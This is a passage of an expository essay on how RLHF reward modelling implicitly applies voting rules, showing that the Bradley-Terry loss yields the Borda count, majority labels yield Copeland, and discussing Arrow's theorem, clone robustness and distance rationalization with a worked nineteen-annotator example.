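# How to justify a rule for combining annotators' preference rankings into one reward

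## Why combining annotators' rankings requires a choice of rule

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which answers are better. Developers use it for qualities that most people can recognise but nobody can fully specify in advance, such as tone, tact, or the right amount of caution in answering a medical question. The people who supply the judgments, called annotators, are usually paid contractors, and they often disagree. Their conflicting judgments have to be combined into a single standard of quality to train the model. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, offers many rules for doing this, and they do not all produce the same standard.

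### From judgments to a trained model

The recipe that later work treats as standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on answers written by contractors. Then it showed a contractor a prompt with four to nine responses and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons for training, so nine responses yield 36. About 40 contractors did the work, on about 33,000 prompts.

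Many teams show annotators two responses at a time instead of asking for a ranking. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes interfaces that also let annotators mark the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale. In the early work with the eight-point scale, developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training.

The comparisons serve to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y), for quality. The usual method assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

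P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scored response a chance of about 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 about 88 per cent. For a comparison in which the annotator chose y_w and rejected y_l, the Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), and training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss. The formula has no term for who the annotator is. If one contractor prefers y to y′ and another prefers y′ to y, both comparisons go into the average, and the same two scores are used for both people.

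In the last step the developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores, subject to a penalty for drifting away from its earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of what voting theory has to say about this kind of training, write the objective for a given prompt as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base).

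Here π is the model in training, π_base is the model it started from, and KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the ideal case, the solution multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(β r(x, y)) and rescales. If two responses' scores differ by 0.1, the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other rise by about a tenth when β = 1 and more than sevenfold when β = 20. A small change in how the reward model resolves annotators' disagreements can therefore greatly change what the language model writes.

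RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's first training on raw text. Lambert places it beside training on worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and says it mainly handles style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Two careful people comparing the same pair of answers are likely to disagree on such matters. The contractors who compared answers for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, although OpenAI had picked them partly for agreeing with its own researchers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that even the researchers on the project agreed with one another only about 60 per cent of the time when they compared four texts at once.

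Some of this disagreement is surely error, which more data would average out. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that agreement between researchers ranged from about 65 to 80 per cent, depending on the difficulty of the comparison, and reached about 95 per cent on comparisons they had discussed. It also reports that taking the most common label among three annotators, instead of a single label, raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. But taking the most common label is already a voting rule, majority vote, and the increase is an improvement only if the researchers' opinion is the right standard.

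Collecting more data does not resolve disagreement between annotators who want different things from a model. Halpern and colleagues argue that reward modelling then becomes a form of preference aggregation, with the trade-offs set implicitly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling comparisons from many people does not reveal a neutral human preference, because the resulting score also depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and which loss they minimised. The same holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. Developers therefore adopt such a rule even if they have never thought about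 voting. For example, in an idealised setting, the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to the Borda count.

Developers could avoid combining preferences in some cases by giving each person their own model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a step towards this, low-rank reward modelling, in which each annotator gets a personal reward built as a weighted mix of a few shared ones. This keeps individual preferences separate for longer, but it doesn't provide a way to combine them, which is still necessary when one model has to answer everybody or when the answer given to one person affects others.

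### One set of rankings, three winners

The list of all annotators' rankings of the same set of responses is called a preference profile. An aggregation rule is a function that turns a profile into one winner, one ranking or one set of scores. Suppose that nineteen annotators rank three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt:

| Number of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
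| 3 | A, C, B |
| 6 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |
| 4 | C, B, A |

Plurality, the rule used in many political elections, counts only first places. A has 7 first places, B has 6 and C has 6, so A wins even though ten of the nineteen annotators ranked it last.

The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives a response one point for each response ranked below it. With three responses, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. A gets 7 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 16 points, B gets 6 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 20, and C gets 6 × 2 + 9 × 1 = 21, so C wins. Plurality and Borda are both scoring rules, which give fixed points for each position in a ranking and add them up. They differ only in how many points each position earns.

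Another approach, which goes back to Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet, compares the responses two at a time. B beats A and C, each by 10 annotators to 9, and C beats A by 12 to 7. A response that a majority prefers to each of the others is a Condorcet winner, and here it is B. The Copeland rule ranks responses by the number of pairwise comparisons they win. B wins two, C one and A none, which gives the ranking BCA.

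The Kemeny rule gives BCA by a different count. For each possible ranking of the responses, it counts the pairs on which each annotator disagrees with that ranking, adds up these counts, and picks the ranking with the lowest total. The total for BCA is 25, because 9 annotators prefer A to B, 9 prefer C to B and 7 prefer A to C. The total is 26 for CBA and between 27 and 32 for the other four rankings.

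So the same nineteen rankings can make A, B or C the winner, depending on the rule, though each rule is reasonable and gives every annotator the same say. The example is deliberately close, and B would also win under Borda if one annotator switched from CBA to BCA. A response's Borda score is the number of pairwise preferences it wins over all annotators and all rivals, which is 10 + 10 for B and 9 + 12 for C. C wins under Borda because of its wide margin over A. Copeland ignores the size of margins, and so does Kemeny when some ranking agrees with all the majorities, since it then returns that ranking. Supporters of B and C therefore disagree about whether C's comfortable win over A, compared with B's narrow one, should count in C's favour against B. People who see the margin as evidence of broad appeal will think it should, while people who think a contest between B and C concerns only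 those two will think it shouldn't, and the rankings themselves don't settle the disagreement.

How developers store the data further limits which rules they can use. Once they have split the nineteen rankings into 57 comparisons and pooled them, they can still calculate the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny results, but not the plurality winner, because the pooled comparisons don't record each annotator's first choice. For example, two annotators who rank the options ABC and CBA produce one vote each way on every pair. Two annotators who rank them BAC and CAB produce the same pooled comparisons, although their favourites are B and C instead of A and C. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey take only the pairwise proportions as input, so pooling excludes some rules before training starts.

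### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

With only two responses there is little to argue about, and majority vote has hardly a rival (a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May singles it out on mild conditions). The natural thought is to extend it to larger sets by deciding each pair by majority. This worked for the nineteen annotators, but it does not work in general. Three annotators are enough for it to fail:

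- the first ranks A, B, C;
- the second ranks B, C, A;
- the third ranks C, A, B.

A beats B by two to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. A reward model cannot reproduce this cycle, because no three numbers satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). It has to override at least one majority or give all three responses the same score.

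How often that happens with real annotators is an empirical question. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues (2025) that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. This cannot hold for every population, since a thousand annotators who all agree produce no cycle, so any such result depends on an assumption about how preferences arise.

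The best-known theorem in the field shows that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow set it out in a monograph of 1951. It concerns rules that take in a profile of rankings and return one complete and consistent ranking, ties allowed, of three or more responses. Arrow asked for four things:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a ranking for every possible profile, however strange.
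- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one response to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two responses depends only on how the annotators rank those two against each other.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single annotator whose every preference becomes the collective one, whatever the others think.

No rule meets all four conditions. The full proof is longer, but the cycle contains most of the idea, and a slightly weaker theorem follows from it in a few lines. This theorem replaces non-dictatorship with the stronger demand that the rule treat all annotators alike and all responses alike. With three annotators, independence then means that every two-to-one split must be resolved the same way. If the side with two votes always wins, the profile above produces a cycle, and if the side with one vote always wins, it produces the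 same cycle in reverse. Every two-to-one split must therefore be a tie. Suppose the three annotators rank the responses ABC, ACB and CAB. A and C are split two to one, and so are B and C, so A ties with C and C ties with B, which means A must tie with B. But all three annotators prefer A to B, so the rule violates Pareto optimality. Arrow proved that the conditions still conflict under the much weaker demand that no annotator be a dictator.

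Most familiar rules violate independence. In the example with nineteen annotators, suppose two of the six who rank BCA move A up one place, to BAC. Nobody has changed their ranking of B against C, but C falls to 19 Borda points while B stays at 20, so B overtakes C. Plurality also violates independence. If two of the four who rank CBA switch to BCA, B passes A by 8 first places to 7, although nobody has changed their ranking of A against B. Copeland and Kemeny satisfy independence when there is a majority ranking, because both return it, but they can violate it when majority preferences contain cycles or ties.

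Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet all four conditions on every profile, so anyone defending a rule needs to explain which condition it gives up and why that is tolerable. Some rules are still better than others. Borda breaks Arrow's conditions, and so would a rule that ranked everyone's favorite last, but nobody would consider the two equally good. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against naively reading Arrow's theorem as making direct public input untenable. They think the properties worth having depend on the decision at hand. This seems right, though it leaves open who decides which properties those are.

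One can also get around the theorem by restricting the profiles. For example, if an odd number of annotators differed only over length, and each liked a response less the further it was from their ideal length, majorities would not cycle. Disagreements about honesty or tone may not follow such a simple pattern. Another way is to use more than rankings. Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order of each person's preferences, not their strength, and Lambert mentions the assumption that utilities can be compared between people as a theoretical challenge to results of this kind. This is awkward for RLHF because the standard comparison does not record the strength of a preference, and developers have often discarded that information when they had it.

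### What a justification would have to do

Even if several reasonable rules disagree and no rule can have every attractive property, a developer needs a reason for choosing one. Borda is easy to compute, and developers get it by default when they use the usual loss. Choosing it for those reasons may do no harm for many prompts. But a majority of the annotators preferred B to C, and Borda's being the default doesn't justify training the model towards C to them. A justification that is not arbitrary has to meet three requirements.

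An argument for a rule has to rest on premises that are plausible apart from the result. Suppose someone argues that response B should win because it is the Condorcet winner and a Condorcet winner should always win. The argument is valid, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that B should win, because they will doubt the premise for the same reason. A premise about something else would do better, such as one about what annotators' mistakes look like or how a bad response harms the people who receive it. Equal weight for every annotator is also a premise of this sort, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that one may want to depart from it when text disproportionately affects a minority group, by giving more weight to annotators from that group.

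A justification for a rule also has to exclude rival rules. Pareto optimality is a very safe premise, but it rules out none of the responses here because the nineteen annotators aren't unanimous on any pair. Many other arguments exclude only some rivals. For example, A loses to both other responses, which is an objection to plurality but doesn't settle the choice between B and C.

Finally, the argument must apply to the data and models that developers actually use. The voting theory above assumes a fixed list of candidates and a full ranking from every voter. Dai and Fleisig point out that in RLHF the possible responses are endless, each annotator sees only a few of them, each response reaches only a few annotators, and the result has to be a score that extends to responses nobody has judged. In the InstructGPT data, most comparisons had a single annotator because of cost. That data contains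 nothing like the table of nineteen rankings, so we need a further argument before we can use a theorem about such tables to draw conclusions about the trained model.

There are five positions on how to meet these demands. The first is that the rule should consider the profiles whose winner is beyond dispute, such as those in which everybody has the same favourite, and choose the winner of the one nearest to the actual profile. The second is that there is a correct ranking which annotators perceive with some error, so the rule should find the ranking that best explains what they reported. The third, the axiomatic position, is that we should list the properties any fair rule must have and look for the only rule that has them all. The fourth, the welfare view, is that rankings matter as evidence of how much good a response does people, and that the best rule is the one that loses the least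 of that good in the worst case. The fifth is that such arguments probably can't bind the people who have to live with the model, and that the rule should come from a procedure they can accept as legitimate.

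## Which voting rule standard reward modelling applies

The proof that the Bradley-Terry loss is equivalent to the Borda count requires only a derivative and a little algebra. The assumptions matter because changing them changes the winner.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

Take one prompt with a fixed set of responses, and suppose that every annotator has compared every pair. Let p(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, so that p(y, z) + p(z, y) = 1. Suppose also that the reward model can give each response any score, whatever scores it gives the others. The Bradley-Terry loss for this prompt is

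L(r) = −Σ p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses and σ is again the logistic function.

Now move the score of one response, y, and see how the loss changes. The slope of −log σ(t) is σ(t) − 1. Each rival z contributes two terms, one for the annotators who preferred y and one for those who preferred z, and together their slope comes to

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z).

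This is the share of annotators that the scores predict will prefer y, minus the share who did. At the minimum the slopes for y add up to zero, so

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ p(y, z),

with both sums running over the rivals of y. The right-hand side is y's Borda count divided by the number of annotators, since a response earns one Borda point each time an annotator ranks it above a rival.

We still need to show that a larger right-hand side means a higher score. Adding σ(0) = ½, the term for z = y, to both sides turns the left-hand side into f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y. The function f is the same for every response and always rises with t. So a response with a higher Borda count has a higher score, and responses with equal Borda counts have equal scores.

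The proof doesn't assume that annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, so the fit returns the Borda order whether or not they do. If they do, the fit also recovers the scores behind their choices. The proof does assume that a minimum exists, which fails when the responses split into two groups and every annotator prefers everything in one group to everything in the other. Theorists therefore often add a penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(y)², which keeps the scores finite. The proof still works because the penalty only adds a rising term to f.

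For the nineteen annotators, the fitted scores are about 0.35 for C, 0.28 for B and 0 for A. (Only the differences matter, so A's score can be set to 0.) These scores imply the following numbers of annotators out of 19:

| Comparison | Annotators who preferred the first | Number the scores imply |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 12 | 11.16 |
| B over A | 10 | 10.84 |
| C over B | 9 | 9.84 |

The totals match the Borda counts; C's two numbers, for example, add up to 21. But each comparison is off by 0.84 of an annotator, and for C against B the error reverses the majority. Training still produces these scores because no others give a lower total loss over the three comparisons.

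Halpern and colleagues find the result's central equation in a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on rating players from tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and others did so later, all assuming that the win probabilities really came from a Bradley-Terry model. In 2009, Anderson and three co-authors stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

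The assumption that scores can be set freely is the most obviously unrealistic one, because a real reward model computes them from features that responses share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a rule whose rewards are linear in such features cannot implement Borda.

### What the reward model does not know about the annotators

Siththaranjan and colleagues noticed that the theorem covers more than disagreement between people. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions they were following, and momentary mistakes. The loss combines all of these by the same rule, whether or not it makes sense to treat them alike.

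Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority badly needs the information. With only two responses to compare, Borda is the same as majority vote, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, even though including it would do more good on average.

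With more responses, a response's Borda score can be interpreted as its average percentile across the annotators' rankings. Percentiles compress strong feelings, so a response that would ruin someone's application and one that would merely bore them can both rank near the bottom. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat this as only a defect, since a model that served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous too. They prove that the fitted order matches the order of average utility when the hidden part behaves like noise with the same distribution for every response, but that no method can recover that order in every case from comparisons alone.

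Borda scores and average utility can differ widely. In a small simulation, the alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. An alternative a below 0.8 had utility a for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it had utility 2a for half the population and zero for the other half, so its average utility was still a. The alternatives 0.9 and 0.4 therefore had average utilities of 0.9 and 0.4, but both had a Borda score of one half, because half the population ranked 0.9 at the bottom. The fitted scores followed Borda closely and departed from average utility in the same way.

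They then used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on the pooled data gets no information about which question the annotator was answering. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, each paired with one safe and one harmful response.

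| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful response scores higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

These figures show that pooling two standards has a drawback, but they are weak evidence for Borda in particular, because almost any compromise between the two standards would give intermediate results. The simulation is the better test of the theorem.

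As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a spread of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A wide spread suggests that hidden context matters. In one version, ranking responses by the average of the spread gave the harmful response the higher score on 32.1 per cent of jailbreaks, a worse result than the ordinary pooled model's. Ranking them by the bottom hundredth of the spread cut this to 13.4 per cent, and agreement on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 per cent. So a developer can detect a conflict without knowing its source, but choosing to rank by the low end of the spread is a separate decision about how to settle it.

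Annotators can also gain under Borda by misreporting their rankings. In the earlier example, two annotators switched from BCA to BAC, which put B ahead of C in the combined ranking. They could have been lying to make their favourite win, and no one could tell from the pooled data.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Suppose the developer has all nineteen votes on each pair but keeps only the majority's choice before fitting. The 10 to 9 vote for B over C becomes a single label, "B is better". According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects reduce their data in this way and treat the minority votes as noise.

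Every p(y, z) is now 1 or 0, so the sum of p(y, z) over the rivals of y is the number of majority contests that y wins. The theorem still holds, so the fit now gives the Copeland order, BCA. The annotators and the loss are the same, but B comes first instead of C because of a step that a developer may well have considered data cleaning.

The size of the scores also changes. When every label agrees with the order B, C, A, doubling all the gaps between scores always lowers the loss, so the scores grow without limit unless there is a penalty. With one loss term per pair and a penalty of λ = 0.1, B ends up about 1.8 above C, and C about 1.8 above A. With λ = 0.01, both gaps are about 3.4. The two gaps are equal even though one majority was 10 to 9 and the other 12 to 7. The penalty determines their size, and the annotators affect it only through the order.

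Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use the same mathematics to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though it fails standard tests from voting theory, such as Condorcet consistency, which requires a rule to put the Condorcet winner first. They argue that developers usually collect only one annotator's label for each comparison. The labels are then 1 or 0 without any vote, and the fitted model gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one, even if other labels form cycles. For data with several annotators per comparison, they recommend taking the majority label for each comparison before fitting the model, which gives the Copeland rule.

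Later papers state the result more briefly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* accurately reports that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority and Condorcet consistency when a single evaluator labels each comparison, but it leaves out how Xiao and colleagues define a majority. They count only the comparisons in the data, so with one label per pair the majority is one person. The Condorcet winner in their result is the response that won all of its comparisons in the data, which may not be the response that most people prefer.

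If one of the nineteen annotators is drawn at random for each of the three pairs and gives a single label, B wins both of its comparisons about 28 per cent of the time, C 30 per cent and A 17 per cent. In the remaining 25 per cent, the labels form a cycle. The fitted model reflects the labels in every case, but it ranks B, the true Condorcet winner, first slightly less often than C.

In data like OpenAI's for InstructGPT, one contractor usually ranked all the responses to a prompt. The guarantee is then that the fit reproduces that contractor's ranking, which is reassuring about the fit but doesn't show how to settle disagreements between contractors. Those disagreements probably still affect training, because a network trained on thousands of similar comparisons, each labelled by a different person, cannot easily fit every label separately. It will tend to learn the share of people who prefer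 one kind of response to another, and fitting those shares moves the result back towards Borda.

### Which responses get compared

In the proof, every pair of responses was compared equally often. But developers draw the responses from a language model, which produces some kinds of answer far more often than others. If both responses in each comparison are independent draws from the same distribution, the proof still works, but the score of y now rises with the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a response drawn from that distribution.

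This makes the winner depend on how often losing responses are drawn. Let a be the share of draws that are A. If Borda scores run from 0 to 1 and a response drawn against itself counts as a tie, C's score minus B's is (5a − 1)/38. So C wins if A makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and B wins if it makes up less. B narrowly beats C directly, but C gets 12 votes against A while B gets only 10, so drawing A more often helps C relative to B.

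A loses to both other responses and nobody proposes to train the model towards it, but how often it appears in the comparisons determines whether B or C gets the higher reward. If developers collect fresh comparisons from an improved model that seldom produces A, the reward can switch from favouring C to favouring B without any annotator changing their mind. This seems hard to justify. Judging a response against the alternatives the model would actually give makes some sense for measuring improvement on the current model, but how often the model gives each alternative is not a fact about what people want.

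The match with the Borda order also depends on drawing the responses in each pair independently. If developers instead pair strong responses mainly with other strong ones, for example, different responses face different opponents and the function f is no longer the same for all of them. The fit then partly adjusts for the strength of the opposition, as a chess rating does, so its order can differ from the Borda order.

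### Near-copies

Language models often produce the same answer several times in slightly different words. Suppose the sample also contains a near-copy of B, and every annotator ranks it directly below B. The Borda counts become 39 for B, 30 for C, 25 for A and 20 for the copy. B has overtaken C, although nobody has changed their ranking of A, B and C. B gains 19 points because all nineteen annotators rank it above the copy, while A and C each gain only 9.

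Part of the change comes from the annotators' unanimous preference for the original over the copy. If they split evenly on that pair, B and the copy would have 29.5 points each, and C would stay ahead with 30. But adding copies also makes A a smaller share of the responses. With three copies and even splits among all four versions of B, A is only one response in six, so each version of B has 48.5 points and C has 48.

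Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding duplicates of a candidate cannot change the result. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the idea to reward models. They ask that adding a response sufficiently close to an existing one should change the learned scores as little as one likes, and should give the two nearly equal scores. They prove that the standard loss fails this test even with the penalty, and propose a weighted one:

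−Σ w(y) w(z) p(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)².

The weight w(y) measures how much of the space of possible responses y represents. Each response is a point in this space, located by its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text. The weight is the share of the space that is closer to y than to any other response in the data. In the paper's illustration, three responses sit at corners of a square, and the one at the top right has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy a tenth of the square's width away reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy about 0.395, while the other two weights change only a little. Together, the original and its copy have a weight of about 0.42, close to the 0.375 that the original had alone.

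Minimising the weighted loss ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which a win over y counts in proportion to w(y). Suppose A, B and C each start with a third of the space, and the four versions of B then share B's third. If the annotators split evenly among the versions, each version has B's original score, and C again leads by its original margin.

The weights do not fix the case with one copy and a unanimous preference, though. When B and its copy each get a sixth of the space, B scores 0.60 and C 0.54. The theorem of Procaccia and colleagues doesn't cover that case, because they assume that an annotator's reward changes smoothly with distance and that annotators choose between nearly equal responses almost at random. This assumption seems fair when two responses differ only by an adjective, but it fails if annotators consistently prefer one of two near-identical texts, for example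 by always choosing the shorter.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions about art did once near-copies were added. With the weighted loss, the averages barely changed. Each description appeared in only one comparison, which is closer to practice than the theorem's assumption of plentiful data on every pair. The experiment shows that the problem can occur with a trained network, but Procaccia and colleagues are clear that it does not show how often.

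A larger difficulty is that someone has to choose the distance. Two sets of medical instructions that differ only in the dose may be close together in an embedding, even though the difference matters to a patient, while two answers with the same content in different styles may be far apart. Someone must also define the space of possible responses. The Paris experiment used a cube in the embedding space, and other choices gave similar results there. In general, though, a response in an empty corner of the cube gets a large weight even if no person or model would write anything near it. The weighted loss therefore changes the distribution of opponents from the model's own output to a uniform distribution over a space that the developer has defined. The new distribution is less sensitive to which responses happen to be sampled, but the annotators chose neither distribution.

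### How training magnifies small gaps

A gap of 0.07 between C and B might look too small to matter. Whether it does depends on β, which sets how strongly the last stage of training follows the reward. The ideal solution for a given prompt is

π*(y) = π_base(y) e^(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the training objective, which becomes (1/β)(log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)). The divergence KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible policy is π* itself.

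The odds of C over B are therefore the base model's odds multiplied by e^(0.07β). If the base model gives A, B and C equal chances, the results are:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| 5 | 9% | 37% | 53% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 20% | 80% |

At β = 20, the model gives C four times as often as B, although ten of the nineteen annotators prefer B. This strong tendency towards C comes from an error of less than one annotator in the fit.

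How often the trained model gives a response also depends on how often the base model gave it. Halpern and colleagues point out that, in the ideal case, the Borda order determines which responses training raises most relative to their starting probabilities, not which ones end up most common. If the base model produced B six times as often as C, B would remain the more common answer even at β = 20.

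Majority labels make the contrast sharper. With the penalty of 0.1, B's reward is about 1.8 higher than C's, which multiplies the odds of B over C nearly sixfold at β = 1 and makes C extremely rare at β = 20. Developers who tune β by watching how the model behaves would probably choose a smaller value for such large rewards, so the comparison at equal β exaggerates the difference in strength. Within the standard method, though, fitting the vote shares still trains the model towards C, while fitting the majority labels trains it towards B. Some other methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback, train on the pairwise preferences without reducing them to scores.

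## The view that the rule should find the nearest consensus

The consensus view starts from profiles whose winner nobody would dispute. If all nineteen annotators had put C first, for example, a developer could train the model towards C without any theory of voting. On this view, a divided profile is an imperfect version of an agreed one, so the rule should find the agreed profile that differs least from it and elect that profile's winner.

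The economist Shmuel Nitzan developed the idea around 1980, and in 2008 Meskanen and Nurmi showed that many known rules fit it. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko work out the general theory in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*. On their account, a group must first agree on which profiles count as a consensus and how to measure the change from one profile to another. Those decisions determine the rule. The view is attractive partly because people who cannot agree about Borda and Copeland may still agree about the easy cases. The resulting rule also departs from what the annotators said only as far as it must to reach a consensus.

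### What counts as consensus and what counts as near

A consensus class is a set of profiles whose winner people treat as beyond dispute. Elkind and colleagues work with four:

- all annotators report the same ranking, and its top response wins;
- all annotators put the same response first, whatever they think of the others;
- more than half of the annotators put the same response first;
- some response is a Condorcet winner.

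Each class includes the one above it, so classes further down the list fix the winner for more profiles in advance and give more people grounds to object. The nineteen rankings belong only to the Condorcet class, with B as the winner. Anyone who favours C because of its wide margin over A will deny that a 10 to 9 vote is a consensus.

Plausible standards of consensus can even contradict each other. In an earlier manuscript of their paper, Elkind and colleagues mention the Lorenz winner, which is roughly a candidate with at least as many first places as every rival, at least as many places in the top two, and so on down the ranking. In their example with fifteen voters, candidate a beats both rivals by 8 to 7 and so is the Condorcet winner. But b has 7 first places to a's 6, and all three candidates appear in the top two ten times, so b is the Lorenz winner.

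A distance assigns a number to every pair of profiles. It must be zero between a profile and itself, positive between two different profiles, and the same in both directions. It must also obey the triangle inequality, d(P, Q) ≤ d(P, R) + d(R, Q), so going from one profile to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

Given a consensus class and a distance, the cost of a response is the distance from the actual profile to the nearest consensus profile in which that response wins. The rule elects the response with the lowest cost, or several if they tie. Voting theorists call a rule distance-rationalizable if some class and some distance yield its winners on every profile. (The term has nothing to do with whether a single reward can fit the annotators' choices.)

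### Three ways to count and three winners

Suppose the aim is an agreed top choice, and distance is the number of annotators who would have to change their ballots. Seven annotators put A first, so A needs 12 changes, while B and C need 13 each, and A wins. This rule is equivalent to plurality, because the response with the most first places always needs the fewest changed ballots.

A rule with the same aim can instead count swaps of neighbouring responses within the rankings. Lifting a response to the top takes one swap from second place and two from third. A is second on 2 ballots and last on 10, which makes 22 swaps. B is second on 8 and last on 5, which makes 18. C is second on 9 and last on 4, which makes 17, the fewest, so C wins. This rule is the Borda count, since a response needs one swap for every rival that an annotator ranks above it.

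Finally, we can still count swaps but require the annotators to share a whole ranking. This gives the Kemeny rule, because each swap removes one pairwise disagreement. BCA is therefore again the ranking that takes the fewest swaps to reach, and B wins.

The table gives the costs for both ways of counting and all four classes.

| Consensus to reach | Ballots to replace for A, B, C | Winner | Swaps for A, B, C | Winner |
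|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | 15, 13, 15 | B | 31, 25, 26 | B (Kemeny) |
| Same top choice | 12, 13, 13 | A (plurality) | 22, 18, 17 | C (Borda) |
| Absolute majority | 3, 4, 4 | A (plurality) | 4, 4, 4 | three-way tie |
| Condorcet winner | 3, 0, 1 | B | 4, 0, 1 | B (Dodgson) |

In the bottom row, B wins under any distance, because the profile already counts as a consensus for B. The Dodgson rule, which Lewis Carroll proposed in 1876, elects the response that needs the fewest swaps to become a Condorcet winner.

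The usual Bradley-Terry fit orders responses by their Borda counts, so standard reward modelling already has a nearest-consensus rationale. It favours the response that needs the fewest swaps to become everybody's favourite. Fitting majority labels, which gives the Copeland order, has a similar rationale. Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance Rationalization of Social Rules*, compare profiles by how many majority contests come out differently. On this measure, Copeland elects the response that needs the fewest reversals to become a Condorcet winner. B needs none, C one and A two. (Some different profiles are at distance zero, so this is a distance only in a looser sense.) A developer could therefore cite the nearest consensus to defend either training method, even though the two methods train the model towards different responses.

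The three-way tie in the table arises because a response needs only ten first places, which each can reach in four swaps. Ties can be a wider problem when the distance is a sum over annotators. Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance Rationalization of Anonymous and Homogeneous Voting Rules*, prove that ties can make up a large share of all possible profiles unless the consensus class is very well chosen, and they think this casts some doubt on the Condorcet class. When the consensus is a shared ranking or a shared top choice, only a vanishingly small share of profiles end in a tie.

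### Nearly every rule finds some nearest consensus

Bad rules can pass the test too, so passing it does not show that a rule is good. According to Elkind and colleagues, Lerer and Nitzan proved this in 1985, and Campbell and Nitzan generalised the theorem in 1986.

Suppose a rule makes each response in a fixed set the sole winner of at least one profile, and a consensus class contains, for each response, at least one profile in which it is the consensus winner. Then some distance rationalizes the rule with that class if and only if the rule elects only the consensus winner on every profile in the class.

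The proof is short. Suppose the rule does elect the consensus winner alone on every consensus profile. Call two different profiles linked if one of them is a consensus profile and the rule elects its winner in the other. Define the distance as

- 0 between a profile and itself;
- 1 between linked profiles;
- 2 between any other two profiles.

This is a slight variant of the distance that Campbell and Nitzan used. It is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. For three different profiles, any two of the distances between them sum to at least 1 + 1 = 2, and the remaining distance is at most 2. If two of the three profiles coincide, the inequality is trivial.

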